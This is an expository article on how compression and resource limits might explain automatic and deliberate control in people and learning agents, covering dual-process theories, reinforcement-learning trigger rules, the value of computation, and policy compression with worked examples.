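# How Compression and Resource Limits Can Produce Automatic and Deliberate Control in Learning Agents

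## What is dual-process control, and what would explain its origin?

Dual-process control is the selection of actions by both a fast, automatic process shaped by practice and a slower, deliberate process that takes account of what the agent wants now. For example, a driver sets out for a new office, starts thinking about something else, and takes the usual turn towards the old office. The driver knows where the new office is and wants to go there, but the sight of the junction triggers the usual turn before the driver thinks about today's destination.

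Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, start from a case like this and produce such slips in a brain scanner. Their 23 participants learned which of two keys to press for each of six pictures of fruit. A correct press won points and a second fruit, hidden in a box. The researchers then announced that two of the hidden fruits would now lose points, and showed the pictures again, giving participants 1.5 seconds to press or hold back. The median participant pressed wrongly on 5 of the 72 trials that called for holding back, and the worst did so on 47. Yet the median score was perfect when the researchers later asked which picture led to which fruit, so ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation for most of these errors.

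An agent could in principle deliberate over everything or rely on habit alone, so we need to explain why it would have both kinds of process. One group of explanations appeals to limits on time, computation and memory. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) proposes another, that an agent adapts faster to new tasks if it keeps a compressed summary of its own behaviour. The paper uses this idea in a training method called minimum description length control (MDL-C). Psychologists still dispute whether there are two distinct processes or a continuum between extremes.

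### Three traditions that draw a similar line

Cognitive psychologists distinguish automatic from controlled processing. In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) studied people searching for letters and digits in rapid displays. They argued that controlled search requires attention, usually takes items one at a time, and gets harder as the number of items grows, but that people can set it up or reverse it at will. Automatic detection takes long practice to develop, but then it handles items in parallel, is hardly affected by their number, and is difficult to change or suppress.

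One of their experiments shows how difficult this is. Four participants watched streams of consonants for any of four targets. The targets always came from one half of the list of consonants and the distractors from the other half. After about 900 trials, the participants were catching about 90% of the targets. After 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the two halves. Detection fell well below its level before any practice, even though the participants knew about the swap, and it took about 2,100 more trials to return to 90%.

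Students of animal learning instead distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, using a stricter test. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) defines an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. To test this, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unpalatable, and then returns the rat to the lever with no food available. The rat presses less if the action was goal-directed, but keeps pressing if it was a habit. Extended training favours the habit, and Tricomi and colleagues found the same in people. Lesions in rats also separate the two kinds of behaviour. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, keeps behaviour goal-directed even after long training, while damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum makes behaviour habitual earlier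 in training.

The test's accuracy depends on how thoroughly the food has been devalued. If the food is still somewhat attractive, goal-directed responding continues and looks like habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns against this error.

The best-known labels, System 1 and System 2, come from research on reasoning and judgement. Someone choosing a flat may go by the rent alone, or may weigh rent against size, light and distance from work. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define the second, reflective kind of thinking by its heavy use of working memory and its support for hypothetical thought, the simulation of situations that are not present. They treat the other popular contrasts, such as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, or biased and correct, as typical correlates, and a fast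 answer can be right. They have also stopped using the label "System 1" because it groups together many separate systems, some inborn and some acquired through practice.

Engineers have since used the labels for another distinction, based on delay and cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), written for practitioners, calls large language models System 2 machines because they generate text piece by piece, and reserves System 1 for models that output a decision in one or a few passes.

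All three traditions describe a low-effort response fixed by past experience and a more effortful process that can take the present goal into account. Moskovitz and colleagues add that brain studies link the more effortful process in all three to circuits around the prefrontal cortex, and the low-effort response to circuits further back that run through the dorsolateral striatum, though they want more evidence on the anatomy.

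Still, these distinctions do not divide behavior in exactly the same way. Dolan and Dayan call the versions of the dichotomy "only partly compatible". Shiffrin and Schneider's letter detection is automatic by their criteria, but nobody devalued the letters, so it is unknown whether it was a habit in the animal-learning sense. Even within research on habits, the measures disagree. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how much it earned. Frequent repetition strengthened the habit, but this habit strength had little relation to measures based on value. A theory may therefore explain one of these distinctions without explaining the others.

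We can ask about the origin of dual-process control using only the features that accounts of it share. An automatic process maps situations to actions quickly and with little computation. Practice shapes this mapping, which changes slowly. Deliberation is extra computation before acting that can change which action the agent chooses. A trigger is the condition under which an agent starts deliberating instead of acting immediately.

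### Policies, rewards and codes

Most theories that try to explain the division use the language of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from experience to collect as much reward as possible. A driver who tries several routes and gradually takes the quicker ones more often is doing reinforcement learning. Reward is a number that scores what happens, such as minus one for every minute on the road. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. For example, the driver's policy might give a probability of 0.9 to turning left at a particular junction.

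Model-free choice relies on stored values. The driver turns left because turning left here has worked out well. In the commonest scheme the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward to expect from each situation, and after moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s).$$

The agent uses its estimate for the next situation in place of all the reward still to come, so it can learn before the journey ends. Model-based choice relies on predicting consequences, so the driver pictures the road map and works out where each turn leads. If the radio announces that a bridge is closed, a model-based driver can change route at once, whereas a model-free driver has to sit in the queue, perhaps several times, before the stored values come down. Dolan and Dayan describe these methods as two ends of a spectrum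 and associate model-free methods with habitual control and model-based methods with goal-directed control.

Three further quantities come from information theory. Mutual information measures how much an agent's actions reveal about its situation:

$$I(S;A) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a)},$$

where p(s) is how often each situation occurs and p(a) how often the agent takes each action overall. This is the policy's complexity in one particular sense. Suppose the driver has two equally likely destinations, one to the left and one to the right. Always turning the correct way gives 1 bit. Turning the correct way nine times in ten gives about 0.53 bits, and always turning left gives none, since the turn then says nothing about the destination.

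KL divergence is the extra code length that one pays for describing samples from one distribution with a code built for another:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}.$$

If the code assigns probability 0.9 to a left turn, encoding the action takes an extra 0.15 bits for a driver who is certain to turn left and an extra 3.3 bits for one who is certain to turn right. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between what the agent does in each situation and its overall mix of actions.

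Description length applies to a whole body of data. The minimum description length principle is to prefer the model M that gives data D the smallest total

$$L(M) + L(D|M),$$

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and L(D|M) the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the second term its usual form, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened, so that surprises are expensive. Take a record of 100 mornings on which the driver turned left 90 times, for the office, and right 10 times, for other places. The rule "left nine times in ten" is short, but it leaves about 47 bits of surprises to record. The rule "left for the office, otherwise right" leaves none, given a list of the destinations, and is worth having if its extra wording costs less than 47 bits. Over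 ten mornings the saving would be under 5 bits, and the cruder rule would probably win. More data can justify a more complicated model.

In all of these theories, what counts as simple depends on the code used to describe it. A language with a single word for "the office", for example, gives the second rule a shorter description. For neural networks, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about the prior, the distribution over network weights assumed before seeing any data. The prior determines how long a description each setting of the weights gets, and so which solutions count as simple.

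### Four pressures that are easy to confuse

"Limited resources" can mean limits on at least four things: the time before the agent must act, the amount of computation it does, the information its actions carry about the situation, and the length of its written-out policy. Limits on the last two are compression pressures because they penalise complex behaviour or a complex policy. The four can differ greatly, as a comparison of three drivers who must each turn left or right at one junction shows.

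| How the driver chooses | Running time | Computation per choice | Information from destination to turn | Length of the written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | almost none | almost none | 0 bits | a few bits |
| Recalls a memorised turn for each of 1,000 addresses | short | one look-up | at most 1 bit | about 1,000 bits, entry by entry |
| Searches a map for the shortest route | long, unless many steps run at once | large | at most 1 bit | a short search rule, plus the map |

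Only the driver who always turns left scores low in every column. The other two, one using a memorised list and the other planning from a map, may make exactly the same turns, in which case their mutual information is the same. A limit on computation favours the list, because planning can require a lot of search. With three roads out of every junction, an exhaustive search ten junctions deep has to compare 59,049 routes. A limit on description length may favour the planner, because one map serves every address while the list needs a new entry for each. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory, so a shortage of memory and a shortage of computing power can favour opposite kinds of control.

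A process can also be fast without using less computation. Automatic detection in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments is quick because it processes many items in parallel, so its speed is not evidence that it uses less computation in total.

Moskovitz and colleagues use a measure of complexity that is closer to the length of a program than to mutual information, which earlier theories of limited capacity mostly used. In their account, a simple policy is useful because it generalises, and this would be true even if the brain had capacity to spare.

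### Three tests for a claimed origin

When an artificial agent trained under one of these pressures has two processes, the agent may have learned the second pathway or the designer may have built it in. A designer who installs two networks, restricts one, and then observes a simple process alongside a complex one has shown that the arrangement works, but not where such arrangements come from. Often, the origin is mixed. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the number of pathways, but training determined which inputs each one used. They supplied both networks and penalised the complexity of only one. Both networks received the same inputs, but in a navigation task the penalised one learned on its own to ignore the cue for the current goal.

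The same caution applies to people. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants learned to detect particular letters automatically, but they already had the capacity for automatic processing when the sessions began.

It also matters whether deliberation runs all the time or only when something triggers it. Evans and Stanovich favour a default-interventionist design, in which the fast process proposes an answer and reflection may step in. In Sloman's rival theory, both processes run in parallel and any conflict is resolved afterwards. Work on reinforcement learning has mostly taken the parallel view. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, most models compute model-based and model-free values independently and add them. This is hard to reconcile with explanations based on saved effort, because an agent that plans every time and then mixes in a habit has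 saved no planning. An account based on compression does not have this difficulty. In the agent that Moskovitz and colleagues built, both networks run at every step and the more flexible one always determines the final choice, so the agent's habits save no computation when it chooses.

An agent that deliberates selectively needs a way to decide when to deliberate, and that decision must take little computation and come before the deliberation starts. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, finds the leading accounts of this switch conceptually flawed. They assume that intuition cannot produce certain responses, and experiments give that assumption no solid support.

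A final test is whether the division disappears when the pressure is removed. Experiments on people can rarely settle this, because researchers can raise or lower a person's limits but not abolish them. Dolan and Dayan report that model-free choice takes over when people must carry out a demanding second task at the same time. This is good evidence that scarce attention shifts the balance between two processes, but almost no evidence that scarcity created them. With an artificial agent, researchers can set the penalty to zero and train it again. Binz and colleagues did this with a single network that had to choose between options with several attributes. With a penalty on description length, and in conditions that suited the shortcut of relying on one attribute, the network took that shortcut; without the penalty, it weighed the attributes more evenly. Moskovitz and colleagues reproduce this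 result. The penalty produced the shortcut, but the network had only one pathway, so there was no division to remove. A full test would keep both pathways and remove only the penalty, because if researchers deleted the second pathway along with its penalty, they couldn't tell which of the two had been responsible for the division.

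## When is deliberation worth its cost, and why have two processes?

Deliberation is worthwhile only if it might change what the agent does. A driver who would turn left whatever the map showed gains nothing by stopping to read it. We can use this observation to derive a value for thinking, then use that value to derive a rule for when to start.

### The value of computation

Let Q(a) be the reward that would follow from action a. The agent doesn't know Q(a) exactly, so if it acts at once it does best to take the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose it first carries out a computation c, such as tracing a route on a mental map, and gets the result o. It then takes whichever action looks best in the light of o. Since it cannot know the result in advance, it has to average over all the results it might get. The value of computation is the expected improvement minus the cost:

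$$VOC(c) = E_o\Big[\max_a E[Q(a)\,|\,o]\Big] - \max_a E[Q(a)] - \text{cost}(c).$$

Under the trigger rule, the agent deliberates when this value is above zero and otherwise acts. The first term is never smaller than the second, provided the agent's beliefs are sound, because the agent can always ignore what it has worked out. If the same action would look best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and even a very small computation is a waste. Here c can stand for a chain of steps, since several steps may be worth taking together when none is worth taking alone.

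Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer earns nothing, and half the problems are familiar. A fast process gets 90% of the familiar problems right and 50% of the unfamiliar ones. A slow process gets 95% of both kinds right but loses 1 point each time it is used.

| How the agent answers | Familiar problem | Unfamiliar problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 9 | 5 | 7 |
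| Always slow | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Fast if familiar, slow if not | 9 | 8.5 | 8.75, minus the cost of choosing |

On a familiar problem, the slow process raises the expected payment from 9 to 9.5 points but costs 1 point, so its value of computation is −0.5. On an unfamiliar problem, the value is 3.5. An agent that can tell the problems apart and uses the better process for each earns 8.75 points on average, before subtracting the cost of choosing. An agent that always uses the slow process earns 8.5, so switching is better only if choosing costs less than 0.25 points per problem.

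An agent also loses points when it sorts problems wrongly, 0.5 for thinking about a familiar problem and 3.5 for failing to think about an unfamiliar one. Even if sorting itself loses no points, an agent that missorts one problem in eight of each kind therefore loses the whole advantage of switching. An agent has reason to keep both processes only if it faces both kinds of problem, since otherwise one process is best throughout. Switching helps most, by about 0.44 points, when one problem in eight is unfamiliar, because always thinking and never thinking then earn the same.

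So the agent needs a quick way to choose, and fully calculating the value of computation is rarely quick. The agent would have to foresee what each line of thought might yield, which can take longer than the thinking itself. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, treated this as a problem of dividing an agent's resources between reasoning and metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason.

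People may get round the difficulty by learning which method suits which kind of problem. Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, defines the best method h as the one with the best balance of reward R against time T:

$$h^\star = \arg\max_h \; E[R\,|\,\text{problem}, h] - \gamma\, E[T\,|\,\text{problem}, h],$$

where γ is the reward that the agent gives up for each unit of time. In Lieder's model the agent does not work out these expectations afresh. It learns to predict them from features of the problem, by adding the features up with learned weights, so the choice of method takes a single quick calculation. Experiments with people fit this picture. Those who began by thinking too little learned to think more, and those who began by thinking too much learned to think less.

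In choices among several gambles, Lieder found that people used their limited resources, on average, at most 88% as efficiently as they could have. These experiments are good evidence that people learn to weigh the time and effort that thinking takes, but they don't support two systems in particular, because the model chooses from a whole collection of strategies.

### Which signal should start deliberation?

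Theories of habit and planning need a rule for choosing between the two from moment to moment, and the main proposals differ in what the rule compares. The earliest of the three relevant here compares uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) propose that the brain should give control to whichever system estimates an action's value more reliably.

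The planner is more reliable early on, because stored values take many trips to become accurate. But searching through many possible futures is feasible only with shortcuts, which introduce errors that practice does not remove. After enough trips, the stored values become more reliable than the planner, and control passes to habit. This matches the effect of long training on rats.

Taken literally, though, the rule saves no effort, because the agent cannot compare the two uncertainties until the planner has done its search.

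Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, describe an agent that decides in advance whether to search. Its habitual system stores an average value and a range of plausible values for each action. The agent uses only these ranges to estimate how much it would gain by learning an action's true value.

Call the action with the highest stored average a₁ and the runner-up a₂. Learning that action a is really worth x brings a gain in only two cases, which *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* sets out as follows:

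$$G(a,x) = \begin{cases} Q(a_2) - x & \text{if } a = a_1 \text{ and } x < Q(a_2) \\ x - Q(a_1) & \text{if } a \neq a_1 \text{ and } x > Q(a_1) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the top line the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up, and in the middle line another action turns out to be better than the favourite. Averaging G over all the plausible values of x gives the value of perfect information, VPI(a). The cost is the reward that the agent could have collected while it was thinking, which is the average reward per second, R̄, multiplied by the time τ that deliberation takes. The agent deliberates about action a if

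$$VPI(a) > \bar{R}\,\tau.$$

Suppose the driver's stored average for the left-hand route is 5, with an even chance that the route is really worth 2 or 8, while the right-hand route is worth exactly 4. If the driver learns that the left-hand route is worth 2, they switch and gain 2 points. If they learn that it is worth 8, they go left as they would have anyway and gain nothing. The value of perfect information is therefore 1 point on average. If the driver normally earns 0.3 points a second, a two-second search forgoes 0.6 points and is worth making, but a four-second search forgoes 1.2 and is not. If practice narrows the range for the left-hand route to between 4.5 and 5.5, that route is always better than the right-hand one, so deliberation has no value, however quick it is.

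Keramati and colleagues simulated the devaluation test for a rat that presses a lever for food. Simulated animals trained for 40 trials were still deliberating when the food lost its value. They immediately pressed less, choosing the lever no more often than the useless alternative. Those trained for 240 trials had stopped deliberating after about trial 100, and at first they kept pressing. No food arrived during the test, so their average reward fell and they gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate. Eventually they began to deliberate again and changed their behaviour.

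This rule also makes a different testable prediction from a comparison of uncertainties. If two levers earn different foods that an animal likes equally, the plausible values of the two actions overlap however long training lasts, so deliberation could always change the choice and remains worthwhile. Rats in one such experiment remained sensitive to a food's loss of value after extensive training, as did the simulation after 240 trials. In the model of Daw and colleagues, the value of the other action does not affect which system supplies an estimate.

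The fit is imperfect because people's response times grow with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, while the simulated times grew linearly. The rule also relies on the assumption that the planner has perfect information. And because the trigger depends on stored values, it misses changes that the agent has only heard about. For example, someone who is told that their office has moved still has confident stored values at the old junction, so the rule would not prompt deliberation there. This may explain why people take the old route by mistake, but a rule that allows this mistake is not optimal.

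Other evidence on close decisions points the other way. *Capturing Strategic Shifts in An Uncertain World* found that people sometimes preferred an option they had seen often to a more rewarding one, but only when the chances of reward were similar. When options differ little, choosing the wrong one loses little, which lowers the benefit of thinking, but the best choice is also harder to see. Whether a close decision should trigger deliberation depends on which effect is larger.

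### When does planning earn more?

The proposal from Wouter Kool's group compares the systems by what each one brings in over a task. An agent estimates the reward that planning would earn and the reward that stored values would earn, subtracts the extra effort of planning, and leans towards the better system. If planning earns an extra Δ points and the experimenter multiplies all payments by m, the agent should plan more when

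$$m\,\Delta > \text{cost of the extra effort}.$$

Larger payments should therefore lead to more planning, but only in tasks where planning has an advantage for them to multiply.

The two-step task is the usual tool for measuring planning in people, but for years it was unclear whether planning earned more reward in it. A first choice leads with some probability to one of two further choices, which pay off at slowly changing rates. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated the task with agents that mixed model-based and model-free values in eleven different proportions. Across 1,000 runs covering a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, more planning brought no more reward anywhere in that range. Two popular variants gave almost the same result.

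Kool and colleagues traced this to five features of the task, and the list is a fair guide to when planning is worth having:

- The options were too alike. Chances of reward stayed between 25% and 75%, and the average gap between two options was about 17 percentage points. Letting the chances run from 0 to 100% doubled the gap.
- The chances changed so slowly that model-free learning could keep up. Planning helped more when they changed faster, up to a point. If they changed too fast, nobody could learn anything useful about them.
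- In 30% of cases the first choice led to the state that the planner had not aimed for.
- There was a second choice to make. Planning affected only the first, and with two options waiting in either place, each place usually had a decent one.
- Each outcome was a win or a loss, which gave little information about how good the option really was. Paying out a number of points equal to the option's current value gave much more.

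Each correction alone did little, but together they produced a task in which planning earned more. People who played the new version relied more on model-based control than people who played the original, though no one told them to.

We would expect this if people weigh costs and benefits, but the two versions differ in other ways that might have encouraged planning. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Kool's group ran a cleaner test by multiplying the payments on some trials. Larger payments led people to plan more in the new version, where planning has an advantage, but not in the original, where it has none. If people had a general tendency to try harder for more money, they would have planned more in both.

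It is still unclear why people plan to some extent in the original task, where planning gains them nothing. Perhaps they start with a rough estimate of planning's value from ordinary life, where it usually helps, and adjust that estimate only partly for the task.

### How many systems should an agent have?

The trigger rules assume an agent already has a fast process and a slow one. They specify how it should divide its time between them, but not why it has two processes rather than one, or a dozen that think for different lengths of time.

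Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, let the number of systems vary. In their simulations, a system is a process that performs a certain amount of computation. The agent chooses only among the systems it has, because considering every possible amount of computation would be infeasible. They asked which set of systems serves the agent best when it makes a single decision between two alternatives, and when it plans in a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each action changes the situation, partly by chance, and so affects what the agent can do later.

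The best number of systems depended on how variable the environment was and how many resources it took to select a system. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other was slow and accurate. In a longer treatment, *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021), the same researchers found a plausible range of conditions that favour a pair in which the fast system does not deliberate at all.

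A simple calculation, separate from their simulations, shows why both factors matter. Suppose the ideal thinking time for each problem is spread evenly over a range of width w. Each system thinks for a fixed time and loses points in proportion to the square of the difference between that time and the ideal. If n systems divide the range equally, the average loss is proportional to w²/n². Suppose also that one system loses an average of 1 point when problems vary moderately, and that each additional system adds 0.3 points to the penalty for choosing between systems.

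| Number of systems | Total cost if problems vary little (half the width) | Total cost if they vary moderately | Total cost if they vary a lot (twice the width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.25** | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | **0.55** | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | **1.04** |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.15 |

When the problems are much alike, a single system does best. As they become more varied, a second system becomes worthwhile, and then a third. A higher penalty on selection favors fewer systems. With moderate variety, lowering the penalty from 0.3 to 0.1 makes three systems best, while raising it to 1 leaves only one.

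Adding a second system also helps far more than adding any later one. With moderate variety, the second reduces the loss by 0.75 points, the third by another 0.14 and the fourth by another 0.05. Two systems are therefore best whenever the penalty for each added system is between 0.14 and 0.75 points, which is a wide range. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the losses, but two systems would have an advantage in many environments if returns diminish in this way.

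The argument holds even if the agent doesn't reason about which system to use. Milli and colleagues point out that an agent could learn by habit which system to use in each situation. Extra systems would still be a disadvantage, because the agent would have more options to try and would make more poor choices while it learned.

This comes closer than the trigger rules to explaining why there are two processes, because the optimisation produces the number two instead of assuming it. The researchers did choose the set of possible systems, however, and assumed that each additional one makes selection harder. The range of conditions is plausible, but we don't know whether people's actual surroundings fall within it. Finding out would require measuring how much everyday problems vary and how hard they are to tell apart.

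The two systems in this argument differ in how much computation they do, so they could be one mechanism that sometimes stops early and sometimes late. To explain habits in the animal-learning sense, we would also need to know why the process that does less computation stores responses that don't depend on the current value of their outcome.

### Why can people control so few things at once?

All these calculations include a penalty for deliberating but leave its source unexplained. Part of it is the time deliberation takes, but most people also can't plan a route and hold a difficult conversation at once, even though the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen observe that most general theories of cognition assume such limits without explaining them. They propose that the limits follow from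 a good way of learning.

When a child who can name the colour of a patch learns to read colour words aloud, a network could serve both tasks with one shared representation of the spoken words. What it has learned about saying "red" in one task is then available in the other, so it learns the second task faster and may manage a third without being taught. But the shared representation can hold only one word at a time. If the child sees a green patch next to the word "red" and tries to respond to both, the answers conflict. Control is needed to let one task proceed and make the other wait.

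The alternative to sharing representations between tasks is to give each task a separate pathway. Separate pathways do not interfere with each other, so the network can run the tasks in parallel, but each needs its own training. *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* treats this choice as a trade-off between efficient learning and efficient processing. On this view, practice makes a task automatic by giving it its own pathway. An agent that often meets new tasks will rely on shared representations and therefore on control, while one that repeats the same few tasks can use separate pathways.

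A larger network would not necessarily solve the problem. In simulations, even modest sharing sharply reduced the number of tasks a network could perform at the same time, and adding more units hardly raised that number.

People are also limited in how intensely they can concentrate on a single task. Musslick and Cohen suggest this reflects a different trade-off, between stability and flexibility. Concentrating very intensely on one task would shut out distractions but make it hard to switch to another.

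If this account is right, deliberation is costly mainly because it occupies representations that other tasks need. That cost would be a side effect of learning that carries over between tasks, and more neurons or more energy would do little to remove it. The argument has been worked out most fully for doing several tasks at once, and it is less clear how much of the cost of a long chain of planning it explains. One strength of the argument is that it derives both automatic and controlled processing from the same pressure.

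### The case against two systems

Some psychologists think there are not two systems to explain. If the usual lists of contrasting properties describe real systems, the properties on each list should occur together, so that a fast process is also effortless, unconscious and hard to stop. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), argued that two-system theories were conceptually unclear and rested on questionable methods and too little evidence.

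Melnikoff and Bargh sharpened the point in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They considered four properties used to sort mental processes, which are whether a process is conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable. These yes-or-no properties have sixteen possible combinations, but a theory of two types allows only two. Yet mixed cases are common. An experienced typist begins a sentence on purpose and can stop at any moment, but pays almost no attention to the individual keys. Melnikoff and Bargh also complained that nobody had shown that the properties generally correlate.

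In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020), Collins and Cockburn raised a similar objection to the division between model-free and model-based learning. Learning from reward also draws on working memory and on memories of single events, which fit neither category well. Model-based choice combines several abilities, such as learning what leads to what and searching ahead, and these can vary independently. An agent may also search a few steps ahead and rely on stored values beyond that, which makes a single decision partly habitual and partly planned.

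Laboratory findings give the critics some support. Nebe and colleagues found a weak relation between habits of repetition and measures based on value, as we would expect if "habit" covers several things. In a survey from October 2026, Roitman also cites an older objection by the psychologist Magda Osman that one system whose properties vary continuously could explain the same evidence. Roitman keeps the labels to organise ideas but warns against treating them as sharply bounded parts of the mind.

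Defenders of dual-process theory have mostly responded by claiming less. Evans and Stanovich base the distinction on working memory and hypothetical thought, so a process that is slow but unconscious does not contradict their account. *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook et al., 2018) likewise replies that a modern dual-process theory does not require all the properties to occur together. This answers the objection, but if speed and effort are only loosely tied to the distinction, explaining why a fast, low-effort process exists does not automatically explain intuition or habit.

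De Neys instead gives up the idea that certain answers are available only through deliberation. In his revised model, intuition can produce several answers at once, including the logically correct one. Deliberation starts when two intuitions are about equally strong and stops when one becomes stronger than the other. This trigger resembles the overlap between stored values in the work of Keramati and colleagues, except that it does not explicitly weigh the time deliberation takes. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a published reply, objects that such adjustments make the theory harder to refute and argues that experiments should establish the features of each process one by one.

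Others have tried to do without the division into two processes. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* combines habits and goals in one process that gathers evidence for each option until there is enough to act. It argues that asking which part of learning or choosing depends on goals is more helpful than asking whether a habit depends on them in general. *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) compares the properties attributed to each system with a standard model of the mind's architecture, and concludes that they form a spectrum.

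The recent literature has not settled the matter. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes two systems. System 1 looks for the choice that is easiest to make, System 2 overrides it if the result is not good enough, and a weight in the model represents how often that happens. A model like this can describe choices well, but that would not show that two systems made them, because a single process with an adjustable standard for "good enough" might produce the same choices.

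The value of computation does not depend on how this dispute ends. An agent with one process that can run for varying lengths of time still has to decide when to stop, and Lieder has evidence that people make that decision sensibly. When people adjust an estimate away from a starting number, they adjust less if taking longer carries a large penalty and more if errors do. The dispute matters more for the claim that two is the best number of systems. If the properties on the lists vary independently, that claim explains why an agent might have a quick setting and a thorough one, but the other properties of habits and intuitions need separate explanations.

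## How does a limit on information turn a policy into a habit?

The effort of thinking explains why an agent might skip a search, but not why it should then do what it usually does. Policy compression offers a reason. If an agent can use only a little information about its situation, it does best to favour the actions it takes most often. The information theorist Naftali Tishby and his collaborators developed the mathematics, and Samuel Gershman's group at Harvard has used it to explain the behaviour of people and animals.

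*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) treats a policy as a channel that carries information from the situation S to the action A. The policy's complexity is the amount of information it carries, the mutual information I(S;A).

### From a price on information to a bias

The agent looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_s p(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,I(S;A),$$

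where Q(s,a) is the expected reward from action a in situation s. The number 1/β is the price of information, so a small β makes information expensive. The formulas are simplest with I in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

To find the best policy, start by holding the overall frequency of each action, P(a), fixed. In situation s, action a then brings in Q(s,a) and costs (1/β) log[π(a|s)/P(a)], which is large if the agent takes the action much more often here than it does in general. The agent should shift probability towards any action with a better net return than the others. The process stops when

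$$Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{P(a)}$$

is the same for every action it uses. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} P(a')\,e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Without P(a), this is the softmax rule, a standard reinforcement learning rule that makes better actions more likely. The factor P(a) also favors frequent actions. A rare action becomes more likely than a frequent one only if its advantage in reward exceeds 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of the frequent action's frequency to its own.

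The frequencies themselves depend on the policy, since P(a) is the average of π(a|s) over all situations. *Decision, Inference, and Information* points out that they therefore appear on both sides of the solution. A computer can solve the problem by guessing the frequencies, working out the policy, recalculating the frequencies from it, and repeating the last two steps until nothing changes.

### When the rarer action disappears

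Suppose a driver must turn left to reach the office, the destination on 90% of trips, and right to reach the destinations on the other 10%. A correct turn is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

Let the driver begin by turning right very rarely, on a fraction ε of all trips. The formula then gives a right turn a probability of about εe^(−β) on the way to the office and εe^β on other trips. Averaging over both, the new frequency of right turns is

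$$\varepsilon\,\big(0.9\,e^{-\beta} + 0.1\,e^{\beta}\big).$$

If the bracket is less than 1, as it is at β = 2 (0.86), the share of right turns shrinks toward zero with each recalculation. At β = 3 the bracket is 2.05, so right turns become more common until they settle at about 6% of trips. The bracket equals 1 at β = ln 9, or about 2.2, and up to that point the best policy is to turn left every time.

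| β | Information used (bits) | Correct turns to the office | Correct turns elsewhere | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 or less | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.900 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 99.8% | 26% | 0.924 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 99.7% | 55% | 0.953 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 99.8% | 84% | 0.982 |
| 6 | 0.44 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0.998 |

The habit is sensible when using information carries a large penalty. At β = 2, a driver who follows the softmax rule without P(a) turns correctly on 88% of trips of each kind, earning 0.88 and using about 0.19 bits. The driver who always turns left earns more, 0.90, and uses no information.

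The threshold also depends on how unevenly the driver's trips are split between the two kinds. If the rarer kind makes up a fraction p of the total, the threshold is β = ln[(1 − p)/p]. With one such trip in a hundred, the pure habit remains best up to β = 4.6, so repeating one situation favours a habit even if the penalty on information stays the same.

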